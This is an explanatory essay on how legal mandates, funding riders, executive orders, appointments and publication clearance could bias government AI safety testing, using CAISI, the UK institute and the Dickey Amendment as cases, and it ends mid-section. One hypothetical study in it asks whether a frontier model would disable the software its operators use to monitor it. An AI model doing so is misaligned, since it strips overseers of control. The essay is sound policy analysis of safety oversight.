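# How mandates and funding restrictions could distort government AI safety research

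## How government research bodies get their duties, money and permission to publish

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and helps to write technical standards for them. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023. Their scientists and engineers work inside government departments, where elected or appointed officials decide what they study, how much they spend and what they publish. Somebody has to make those decisions when the public is paying, but some ways of making them could favour one answer over another and give the public a biased picture of what the models can do and how dangerous they are. How likely that is depends a good deal on which legal instrument the officials use, and most of the instruments are far older than AI.

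### AI institutes and their tests

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In a simple evaluation, testers give the model a few hundred tasks, such as finding the security flaw in a piece of software, and compare its score with those of other models or human experts. In others, they try to persuade the model to help with something its makers trained it to refuse, or they give it tools and a long task and watch how it proceeds.

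Companies also evaluate AI models, but they sell the models too. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced that the American institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". Government testers can also draw on knowledge that companies lack. The US center works with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on its methods, and it examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses.

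Most of these bodies cannot compel a company to take part. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke contrasts AI testing with car testing, in which federal researchers run cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national safety standards. AI testers set no binding standards, and they usually need the developer's consent to get access to a model. The US center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and relies on voluntary agreements under which companies let the government test their models. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. A presidential order of 2 June 2026, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*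 (2026), left this arrangement voluntary. It only encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026); earlier drafts had set 90 days.

Some developers, however, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can test the model without asking. The center assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after such a release. The US government also has coercive powers over AI companies, but its testers do not hold them. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center played only a peripheral part in that decision.

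The UK institute has much the same job. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and a later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like its American counterpart, it needs companies' consent to access unreleased models, but its budget is about eight times as large, according to the Associated Press.

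### Seven channels of control

A research body's mandate is the set of tasks it has been told to carry out, and these can come from several sources at once. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) attributes the agency's AI work to congressional mandates, executive orders, federal policy, requests from industry and other outsiders, and the agency's own expertise. Money and permission to publish come through other channels. The table lists the main American channels.

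| Channel | Who controls it | How long it lasts | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Until repeal, or until an expiry date in the law | Another law |
| Appropriation | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Usually one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September | Nothing, if Congress lets it lapse; a new law to change it sooner |
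| Rider | Congress, inside an appropriations law | As long as the law that carries it, though Congress often renews it | Leaving it out of the next law |
| Report language | The House and Senate appropriations committees | One yearly budget cycle | Different wording the next year |
| Executive order | The president | Until a president revokes or replaces it | One signature |
| Appointment | The president or the head of a department | As long as the appointing official wishes, unless a law protects the post | A dismissal, which can take a day |
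| Publication clearance | Managers in the agency, its department or the White House | Case by case | A change of mind by whoever withheld the work |

An authorization is a law that creates a body or programme and states its duties, but does not itself provide money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the US center from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the bill would not require it to appropriate more.

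Laws are hard to pass and therefore hard to undo, so their wording matters for years. Much of that wording is settled before anyone votes. At the same committee meeting, members took up a bill directing NIST to improve how it measures the energy and water that data centers use. Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, had planned an amendment that would let NIST study the effects on surrounding communities. She said the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she offered the amendment, and she did not offer it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but members should not assume an amendment would get consideration. If the amendment had passed, NIST would have had a legal basis for research that data center operators might not like.

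An appropriation is a law, usually annual, that lets an agency spend a stated sum. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) uses the standard wording, "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury". That draft dates from mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund, and such delays are normal. NIST gets its money from a yearly act covering commerce, justice and science. President Trump signed the act for fiscal 2026 on 23 January 2026, almost four months after that fiscal year began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). When Congress is late, it often passes a stopgap law that continues the old funding and usually bars new projects.

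The president's budget proposal does not bind Congress. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $854 million for NIST, compared with the $1,847 million Congress enacted for fiscal 2026. An agency facing such a large proposed cut may well put off hiring long before Congress decides.

Riders are provisions attached to appropriations laws. A typical one begins "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to" and then names the forbidden purpose. Officials who spend the money on that purpose break federal law. A rider formally expires with the law that contains it, but it can be renewed year after year because copying last year's text is easier than reopening an argument. Congress has renewed its 1996 rider on gun research for decades.

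Report language has less legal force than the text of a spending bill but is often just as effective. When a committee sends a spending bill to the full House or Senate, it attaches a report explaining what the money is for. In that report, the committee may write that it "expects" an agency to study one subject or "encourages" it to leave another alone. This language is generally not law unless Congress refers to it in the bill. Agencies usually comply anyway, because the same committee will write their budget again next year.

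An executive order is a directive from the president to officials of the executive branch, "requiring them to take or stop some action" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). It needs no vote, but it cannot repeal a statute or appropriate money. Within those limits, it works fast. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By the next afternoon, NIST's general page on AI, first posted in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. Within three weeks, Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, had used internal documents and meeting recordings to report that senior NASA officials were hurrying staff to change the space agency's communications and digital systems.

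The order also had limits. It covers websites, reports, correspondence and other "non-statutory documents", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and it defines the new term by pointing to the definition of artificial intelligence already in the US Code. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Compliance was patchy even inside the executive branch, where half of the 12 projects in one Energy Department announcement kept "AI" in their names. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term except for models at or close to actual superintelligence.

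Appointment is the least formal of the channels. The commerce secretary has had the power to choose the US center's director. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* reports that Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the first. A director can drop or promote a line of work without any new written rule. For some federal posts, Congress has allowed the president or a department head to dismiss the holder only for stated causes. The center's directors have had no such protection, and one lost the job within days in April 2026.

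The last step is clearance, the approval staff need before they publish. It lets colleagues catch mistakes, and it protects classified facts and companies' trade secrets. It also gives managers publication control, the power to delay, edit or withhold sound results. A manager can block a draft by leaving it unread, without formally refusing it. In 2026 the US center stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had to ask why.

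### The US center's names and legal basis

The American institute has had three names in three years, each from the executive branch.

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* give the number and date.
- 1 November 2023: the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, to support its duties under that order. The date comes from Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).
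- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on the first day of his second term. The institute stays open.
- 3 June 2025: in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and keeps it within NIST.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The center becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name already current in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), of 12 October.

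The center outlasted the order that led to its creation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said in June 2025 that the center's primary role appeared more or less the same, despite the new name and Lutnick's attack on "censorship and regulations". It could survive partly because NIST has its own standing authority. Congress gave the agency duties on AI standards in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and a secretary can organize staff under that authority largely as they like. The second renaming changed even less on paper. The duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word the six Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

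The center had no authorizing statute of its own on 25 June 2026, when the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give it one. In May, MeriTalk had described the planned bill as an effort to make the center's work on evaluations and standards permanent. The center still appears to have no such statute, as there was no report by early December 2026 that Congress had enacted this or any similar bill. It has therefore lasted at the discretion of whoever runs the Commerce Department. A secretary who could rewrite its duties through a press release could presumably also close it that way.

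### One study, from proposal to publication

Suppose a team at the center wants to know whether a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) will disable the software its operators use to monitor it.

The research question must first fit the center's mandate. On its page for the center, NIST promises a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Disabling a monitor is arguably a cybersecurity matter, and a sympathetic director would approve the study on that ground. Another director could call the risk speculative, or have the team test a Chinese model instead, which fits the same list of duties equally well. The team has no authorization it can cite in response, and a new executive order or a directive from the secretary could change the list while the team is still drafting its proposal. If the director rejects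 the study in a meeting, outsiders will probably never learn that it was proposed.

Then the team needs money. A small appropriation has to cover everything the center does, so approving this study means not doing another. The committee could influence that choice through report language. If it says it expects more work on foreign models, the director will look for something to cut. Congress could also end the study with a rider, whatever the director thought of it, but the rider would be part of a published law that anyone can read and object to. If the year's appropriation is late, the team may have to wait for it before starting anything new.

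Researchers need access to the model, which no official fully controls. The company can decline or offer a shorter test than the team wanted. It may also be uneasy about a study whose most newsworthy result would hurt sales. The government can change its terms too. When NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, it noted that the center had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

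If the company agrees and the tests take four months, a new director may arrive in that time and move the team to other work. If the study survives, the September order means the team must call the model an "SI system" in its write-up. Under the order's definition, this term doesn't change the finding, but a reader who understands superintelligence in its usual sense, as an intellect beyond human abilities, could misunderstand what the team tested.

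The draft then goes through clearance. The company checks it for trade secrets, and security officials check it for details that would help an attacker. The center's director, NIST and possibly the Commerce Department review it next. The White House may also review it, since two former officials told the Associated Press in the autumn of 2026 that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there. Any of these reviewers may ask for a change with good reason, but they may also delay the draft, and a few months' delay can make the result useless because the company may have replaced the model by then.

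## When setting priorities becomes distorting research

A director who turns down the study of disabled monitors may simply have a better use for the staff. No research body can study everything, and people whose proposals are rejected will complain. The complaint deserves more attention if the director rejected the study because of what it might find.

Distortion is a bias in what the public learns, caused by rules that favour or block research according to what it might find. Rules here include statutes and a minister's spoken instructions. If a government suppresses a finding but a university publishes the same one a week later, the government has attempted distortion but not achieved it. Even a severe bias in what the public learns is not distortion if its causes have nothing to do with anyone's preferred answer.

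Other writers draw the line elsewhere. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) quotes the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's definition of preference bias, in which a result "unduly reflects the researchers' preference for it over other possible results". That is a fault inside a study, whereas distortion can occur even if every study is sound. De Winter (2012) uses "distortion" more broadly, for a health research agenda that pays too little attention to the diseases of the poor. That neglect is real, but it did not arise because anyone feared what the research would find. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, report that malaria, pneumonia, diarrhea and tuberculosis made up 21% of the global disease burden but received 0.31% of health research money. They explain much of this by the market, since a new drug cost companies around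 $800 million to develop and the patients were too poor to cover that.

This is simple underfunding, which more money would relieve, but more money does little to correct distortion. An institute that may publish only favorable findings will use a larger budget to produce more of them.

Three other practices can look like distortion to outsiders. Ordinary priority-setting picks questions by their urgency, cost or chance of success. Ethical limits forbid research methods that wrong people. Legitimate secrecy protects trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. All three leave gaps in public knowledge, and officials who fear a particular answer can use any of them as a pretext.

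One way to tell setting priorities from distorting research is to ask whether the rule would still apply if the expected answer were the opposite. A director who has no engineers to spare for the monitoring study would turn it down even if everyone expected the model to behave perfectly, but one who would find engineers for a reassuring study is distorting the research. Outsiders can't observe the opposite case, so they have to look for indirect evidence, such as the exceptions officials grant, how officials treat a similar study with a more welcome result, or a rule that appears just after an awkward finding.

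### Four points of entry

Research can be distorted by controlling which questions are asked, which methods are allowed, which results are released or how they are summarized. Most of the well-documented examples come from industry, where lawsuits and leaks have exposed internal documents.

The easiest way to avoid an unwelcome finding is to prevent the research that could produce it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites allegations by four Meta staff members that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual reality devices. The staff also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A sponsor can also support research that draws attention elsewhere. The tobacco industry supported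 Wilhelm Hueper, a National Cancer Institute researcher who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was useful to tobacco companies, which wanted the public to think about causes other than smoking.

The choice of method can distort research more subtly. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results as significant at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold for ruling out chance. Collaborative studies of the platform's possible harms to the 2020 election used a stricter one. One of them found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, with p = 0.015. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction may well have been better science, but as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, the same result would have passed the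 standard used for benefits. A government could similarly skew results by letting its AI testers run only short trials without tools, if longer trials tend to uncover more dangerous abilities.

Withholding a result takes more effort, because the work exists and people know about it. In the late 1970s, the oil company Exxon did not disclose its strong evidence of climate change or its accurate forecasts of global temperature. Governments can likewise withhold test reports on AI models.

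A misleading summary can do damage even when every result is public, because few legislators read technical reports. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) uses a computer model to study how policymakers learn when they see only some of the research. In one version, a journalist reports two results each round, one supporting the better of two theories and one supporting the worse. The policymakers approach the truth more slowly than when the journalist reports everything, and often more slowly than when the journalist picks two results at random. Balanced reporting never makes their beliefs more accurate. A minister's office that pairs each worrying AI test with a reassuring one could therefore mislead readers even if everything it writes is true.

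Suppressing a report and blocking a study call for different remedies. A right to publish protects a finished report, but it doesn't help when a director rejects a proposed study in a meeting.

### Three hard cases

Some experiments are banned for moral reasons. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, strictly limits what researchers may do to human subjects. It forbids an abusive experiment whatever the scientists expect to find, so it passes the test. Many people object on similar grounds to research that destroys embryos. Such limits prevent society from gaining some knowledge, but they don't target one particular kind.

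Some moral objections to research are really objections to what it might find. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with American alcohol researchers who wanted to run trials that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, but who said a strong political segment of the population considered that goal taboo. A trial designed to prove that only abstinence works would probably have met less resistance. A neutrally worded law can also favour some answers in practice. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that drug prohibition hinders all research on illegal drugs, but particularly research into their possible benefits. The test therefore has to cover both a ban's wording and how officials apply it.

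Suppose a minister orders an AI institute to study only foreign rivals' models. The institute must study those models whether they turn out safe or dangerous, so any distortion would come from excluding domestic models. The order sets an ordinary priority if the minister would still forbid tests of domestic models when everyone expected them to do well. The minister might do so because another agency already tests them, or because the armed forces urgently need to know what an adversary's systems can do. But if officials let the institute include domestic models whenever these are likely to compare well, the order distorts research.

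If a government ordered its institute to test only foreign models, even for innocent reasons, the institute would have published many faults in foreign models and none in domestic ones after a few years. A careless reader would conclude that the domestic models were safer, so each report should state what the institute was not allowed to test.

In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013), the philosopher Philip Kitcher accepts that some questions should have no public answer, such as how to build a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon from ingredients anyone can buy. He notes in passing that the danger lies in a direct answer, as opposed to the reply "You can't do it." A government running a classified test of whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon faces the same asymmetry. The details are dangerous if the model can help, while publishing a negative result is mostly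 harmless and also good for the company that made the model.

A rule to classify dangerous findings distorts public knowledge, even though its purpose is respectable. If an institute runs ten tests, finds a serious danger in three and publishes only the other seven, every published report is accurate, but the public sees a perfect safety record. Officials can avoid most of this distortion by treating safe and dangerous results alike. They can announce each test before they know the result, keep the method secret whatever the result, and publish only the verdict on a fixed date. Occasionally, criminals could use even the verdict to choose a model. Withholding it would still distort public knowledge, but the government may be justified in doing so.

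### The argument in four premises

The general case against answer-driven rules runs as follows:

1. Rules change which questions researchers study or which results they report.
2. The change follows how welcome the answer would be.
3. Nobody else fills the gap.
4. Readers do not correct for it.

Therefore the public picture is biased.

The argument is valid, but only for cases in which all four premises hold, and each of them is open to challenge.

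Researchers are good at getting round rules. A team that may no longer study "bias" in AI models can measure much the same thing under the name of reliability. Frickel and colleagues accept that scientists have some room for manoeuvre, because funders differ, elites disagree and some projects need no outside money. But interviews by one of the co-authors, Joanna Kempner, and her colleagues suggest that researchers also avoid work that no rule forbids. They asked 41 researchers at prestigious US universities about work they considered off limits. Formal restrictions accounted for only part of it. More often, the researchers had decided what to avoid after seeing a colleague attacked. One avoided experiments on primates in order to "lunatic-proof" his life against animal rights activists. The interviewers chose fields that would show the range of such experiences, so the interviews can't establish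 how common they are. The 1996 rider on gun research is a better-documented case of a government rule.

The hardest claim to prove is that officials change research priorities according to whether they would welcome the answer. Officials rarely know a result in advance, and almost any change of priorities pleases somebody, so a critic can usually find a motive afterwards. However, a funder who has learned which methods tend to produce which results can steer the answer without knowing it in advance. That makes the claim plausible in general, but a critic still needs evidence of unequal treatment in the particular case. Many accusations of distortion will probably fail because critics lack that evidence.

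Other researchers do fill gaps, which is a serious problem for the third premise. If the US center drops a subject, the better-funded UK institute may take it up, and anyone can test a model whose weights are public. In asbestos and climate research, independent scientists eventually found what the companies had kept to themselves, but it took them decades, far longer than most AI models stay on the market. Outsiders also need access, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies control the data needed to study the effects of their products. If a company opens an unreleased model only to a government institute, no outside team can run the tests that the institute left out.

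A reader who knows that the institute ran ten tests can see that three reports are missing and guess why. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* tests the opposite situation, in which a propagandist shows policymakers only the genuine results that favour the worse option. The policymakers can end up believing that the worse option is better, even though nobody faked a result. They do better when they hear from more scientists directly, and they can sometimes spot a biased source by comparing its statistics with those of others. The deception works best when the question is difficult, many scientists are working on it, each study is small, and the policymakers are in touch with few of the scientists.

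However, readers can correct only for distortions they know about. They can see from a rider in a published law that a subject is missing, but nothing alerts them to a draft that a manager never opened. Distrusting all research doesn't solve the problem either, because in these models, some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources lead people to split into camps that never agree.

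### What elected governments are entitled to decide

Supporters of political control can accept the whole argument and still reply that voters are paying for the research, so scientists have no right to overrule an elected government that wants fewer studies of one subject and more of another. Kitcher offers the most interesting philosophical support for this view, though his argument doesn't support everything governments might use it to justify.

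Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when its priorities match those that an ideal discussion would produce. The participants would represent every point of view. Experts would correct the participants' factual errors, and the participants would then revise their wishes in light of what they had learned and what the others needed. In the remaining steps, described in *Science's Social Responsibility* in Issues in Science and Technology, impartial experts would estimate the chances of success, a disinterested arbitrator would draw up possible research agendas, and the participants would vote. The discussion doesn't have to take place, and a government does well to the extent that its decisions match the outcome the discussion would have had.

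On this view, scientists can't claim an exclusive right to set the research agenda. Kitcher considers that claim a leftover from the 17th century, when gentlemen pursued research for their own satisfaction. He equally opposes what he calls vulgar democracy, in which uninformed majorities decide. According to a review in American Scientist, he sees the present arrangement as a form of elitism because scientists make the decisions with the privileged "paymasters" who fund them. Government AI institutes fit this description fairly well.

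Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science gives an elected government good grounds for choosing which questions to study, but far weaker grounds for hiding the answers. The ideal participants need correct information before they deliberate, so a government that suppresses an unwelcome finding leaves voters less able to set the next agenda. Kitcher also applies the ideal to whether findings are properly certified and reach the people who need them. A minister may therefore tell an institute to study cyberattacks before job losses, but has no comparable right to keep a sound report on cyberattacks from the public because it embarrasses the government. If the report included a recipe for an attack, the danger of publishing it would be a good reason to cut the recipe.

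The order to study only foreign models is hard to justify under Kitcher's ideal, whose participants come from the whole world and consider estimates of what future generations will want. He sees no good basis for dividing scientists into national groups that each serve their own citizens. Few governments would accept this view, and a defence ministry has obvious reasons to reject it.

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, criticizes the ideal itself, arguing that valuing democracy doesn't commit anyone to measuring science against an imaginary democratic vote. The usual benefits of democracy, such as its effects on citizens who take part, come from real votes. And even if the ideal procedure always chose the best policy, people are bad at predicting what it would choose. This objection weakens both sides in a dispute over an AI institute. A minister can say that the ideal discussion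 would have endorsed the order, and critics can say the opposite, but neither claim can be checked against a real discussion. Keren does think some failures are obvious without the ideal, such as the neglect of poor people's diseases, which is hard to defend under any plausible idea of equality.

### Undone science

Frickel and colleagues define undone science as research that nobody funds or completes, even though social movements or other civic groups have identified it as potentially beneficial to many people. They argue that elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, so research tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. People who want to challenge a policy then find that the evidence they need does not exist. An elected government can contribute to these gaps without breaking any democratic rule.

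In one of their cases, people living next to refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana suspected that emissions were making them ill. They used cheap devices known as buckets to collect air for a few minutes at a time, often during accidents or flares. In 2001, activists announced that a sample from New Sarpy contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. State experts rejected such comparisons because the legal standards were averages over eight hours or a year. They were right about the standards, but regulators' own sampling was also designed to measure averages, so it could not show whether short peaks were harming anyone. The residents did get Shell to begin extensive monitoring in the town of Norco in 2002, but this too concentrated on long-term averages.

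The experts would presumably also have rejected a bucket sample that showed clean air. If so, their rule passes the test and was not distortion, but it still kept an important question off the agenda. Undone science is therefore a wider category than distortion, and it can result from a technical standard that nobody chose for the answers it would produce.

Neglected research is also harder to identify than the definition suggests. Most of the women interviewed at a British breast cancer charity did not want to influence the scientists' priorities, while a marginal part of the wider movement wanted more research on environmental causes, so it is unclear which of them speaks for the public. Activists can also prevent research, as the animal rights campaigns show. Frickel and colleagues present their four cases as exploratory and leave open how far the findings extend to other fields. An AI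 institute could reasonably start looking for distortion with a list of subjects that outside groups consider neglected, but someone would still have to find out why each subject was missing.

### How a funder can bias a field without corrupting anyone

Kitcher's ideal and the idea of undone science both concern which questions get studied. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) shows that a funder can also bias the answer to a question that everyone agrees is worth studying.

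One historical example is research on drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the 1970s, many doctors believed that preventing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. These researchers published widely, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the default even for scientists without industry money. A large randomized trial reported in 1989 that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

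Morganroth held the same views before and after taking the companies' money, so there was no corruption to expose. Winkle's experience is close to a real-life opposite-answer test. When he identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

To check that unconscious corruption wasn't the cause, Holman and Bruner built a computer model of 20 researchers who want only the truth. Each researcher compares giving the drug, which has a true success rate of 45%, with leaving patients untreated, which succeeds 50% of the time, so the correct conclusion is not to use the drug. The model runs in rounds.

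1. **Methods differ.** Each researcher starts with a method that may make either option look better or worse than it is. The model draws the apparent success rates from normal distributions centred on the true rates, with variance σ². At σ² = 0, all methods are accurate.
2. **Researchers experiment.** Each one tries whichever option currently seems better to them. They differ in productivity, starting at between 50 and 100 trials per round.
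3. **They learn.** They update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using their own data and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
4. **The company chooses whom to fund.** It supports anyone whose method makes the drug's success rate look better than the truth by more than a threshold T. With T = 0.03, a method that shows a success rate above 48% qualifies. Funding adds F trials per round and changes nothing else about the researcher.
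5. **Newcomers arrive.** In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, and the chance of copying any particular one is that person's share of the community's trials.

The money therefore affects both the evidence researchers share and who trains newcomers. Suppose two researchers each run 75 trials, and one receives funding for another 100. The funded researcher shares evidence from 175 trials with colleagues and is 2.3 times as likely as the other to train the next newcomer. After many rounds, the flattering method has spread through the community, even though nobody has changed their method for money.

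When methods varied, even modest funding significantly lowered the chance that the community would settle on the right answer, and more funding lowered it further. Funding made no difference when all methods were accurate, because the company had nobody to select. Greater variety in methods (a higher σ²) made the community less reliable even without the company.

A simulation of 20 ideal scientists can't show how often this happens in real fields or how large the effect is, but it does show that honest researchers are not a sufficient safeguard. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) makes the same point about technology companies, which could bias the record just by supporting scientists whose topics and methods tend to suit them. A government resembles the company in the model only if it has a stake in the answer. For example, it may have promised voters that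 its country's AI is safe, or staked its reputation on AI being dangerous. Such a government could get the picture it prefers by choosing which testing team to expand.

Surprisingly, the obvious remedy, an independent public funder, made the bias worse in Holman and Bruner's model. The funder supported every researcher with more than 75 trials per round, including trials the company had paid for. A researcher with 60 trials of their own and 20 from the company therefore qualified, so the public funder rewarded researchers for having pleased the company. When it ignored company-funded trials, the community became significantly more accurate.

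The first version of that public funder would pass the opposite-answer test because it rewards productivity regardless of results. The test can catch a rule that depends on a study's results, but it can miss a neutral rule that amplifies someone else's bias. A science ministry that awards AI testing grants by counting past reports could make the same mistake if companies had chosen who could write those reports by controlling access to their models.

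## A ban on advocacy that stopped research: the Dickey Amendment

The drug companies in Holman and Bruner's example changed a field by adding money. In 1996, the US Congress changed research on gun injuries by redirecting $2.6 million and adding one sentence to a spending law. Congress did not forbid the research, but the government's main public health agency largely gave it up for more than twenty years.

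### The study that started the dispute

In October 1993, the New England Journal of Medicine published a study of killings in the home by Arthur Kellermann and colleagues. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had funded it. The researchers matched each of 388 victims of homicide at home in the counties around Memphis, Seattle and Cleveland with a neighbour of the same sex and race and a similar age, then compared the households. After they adjusted for drug use, arrests, earlier violence in the home and other differences, keeping a gun was associated with 2.7 times the odds of a homicide in the home. Killings by relatives and intimate acquaintances accounted for nearly all of the extra risk.

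The result was unwelcome to the many people who keep a gun to protect themselves from strangers, and there were reasonable objections to it. People may buy a gun because they are already in danger, and the researchers could adjust only for the risks they had measured. A study of deaths also can't count the times a gun scared off an intruder. Researchers usually answer objections like these with larger and better studies.

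The National Rifle Association (NRA), the leading gun owners' lobby, campaigned to close the CDC's injury center, which funded research on gun violence. The center survived, but an early version of the CDC's budget for fiscal 1997 would have cut $2.6 million, the amount the agency had reportedly spent on gun violence research the year before. In July 1996, Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, told the House that the CDC's recommendations on firearms displayed "an emotional antigun agenda". He introduced a rider that barred the center from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control".

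According to *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (Schwartz 2019), a legal summary for the Congressional Research Service, the final law left the CDC's total funding intact, but the accompanying report assigned the $2.6 million to the study of traumatic brain injury. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* describes this as a budget cut of exactly the amount dedicated to firearm injury research, and CDC officials later described it in similar terms. Congress had redirected the money rather than cut it, but either way the money was no longer available for firearm research.

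Congress acted soon after an awkward finding, which is a sign of distortion that outsiders can observe. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, 2013) states that evidence linking gun ownership to health harms triggered the provision. Dickey said he wanted to stop "federally funded political advocacy". Both accounts could be true, since a legislator who dislikes a finding may sincerely believe that publishing it was advocacy.

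### How a lawful subject became too risky

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid permitted work because they fear punishment for it. The 1996 legislation created the two conditions this requires: some doubt about what the rules permit, or at least about what powerful people will tolerate, and a penalty large enough to make caution sensible.

The doubt came from the word "promote". The CDC could clearly still count gun deaths but not fund a campaign for a handgun ban. Most useful research falls between these two cases. A study might find that locking guns away prevents children's deaths, and legislators might then cite it to support a gun storage law. An evaluation of a licensing law might find that the law works. It was unclear from the rider whether publishing such results would count as promoting gun control.

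Schwartz explains that an official who guessed wrong could be punished under the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits spending money without an appropriation. Wilful violations carry fines of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison, and employees can also lose their pay or their jobs. Prosecution was unlikely, but there was a real risk of angering an appropriations committee. The instruction to spend $2.6 million on brain injuries was only report language, but Schwartz thinks the agency could have suffered politically for ignoring it.

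Officials might refuse to fund a study they believe is lawful because Congress could still punish the center for it. Let *B* be the study's value to the center, *p* the chance that Congress will treat it as advocacy, and *L* what the center would then lose. A cautious official funds the study only if *B* > *p* × *L*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the study is worth $1 million to a center with a $40 million budget, and the official sees a 3% chance of losing the whole budget. The expected loss is $1.2 million, so the official turns the study down. A small risk is enough because *L* is so much larger than *B* for any single study.

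The vague wording kept *p* above zero. Redirecting the money made *L* believable because it showed that Congress knew what the research cost and could take that exact sum. Congress has sustained the threat by putting the rider, or similar wording, into the CDC's spending law every year since 1996. Unlike a permanent restriction, one that needs yearly approval brings the agency's budget and its conduct on guns before the same legislators every year. From 2011, Congress applied the restriction to every agency in the Department of Health and Human Services, including the much larger National Institutes of Health (NIH).

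Officials could settle the legal doubt by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to decide in advance whether a planned use of money was lawful. Schwartz uses a CDC gun study as an example of what they might ask about. A favourable decision would have protected the official who signed the grant, but it could not have stopped a committee from cutting the center's budget the following year.

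The rider also fails the opposite-answer test. It bars officials from promoting gun control but not from promoting gun ownership. A study finding that guns make homes safer would therefore have carried almost no risk for the CDC, while one finding the reverse could have led it to lose a program. After 1993, everyone had a fair idea which answer the center's usual methods were likely to produce.

### One rider, two agencies

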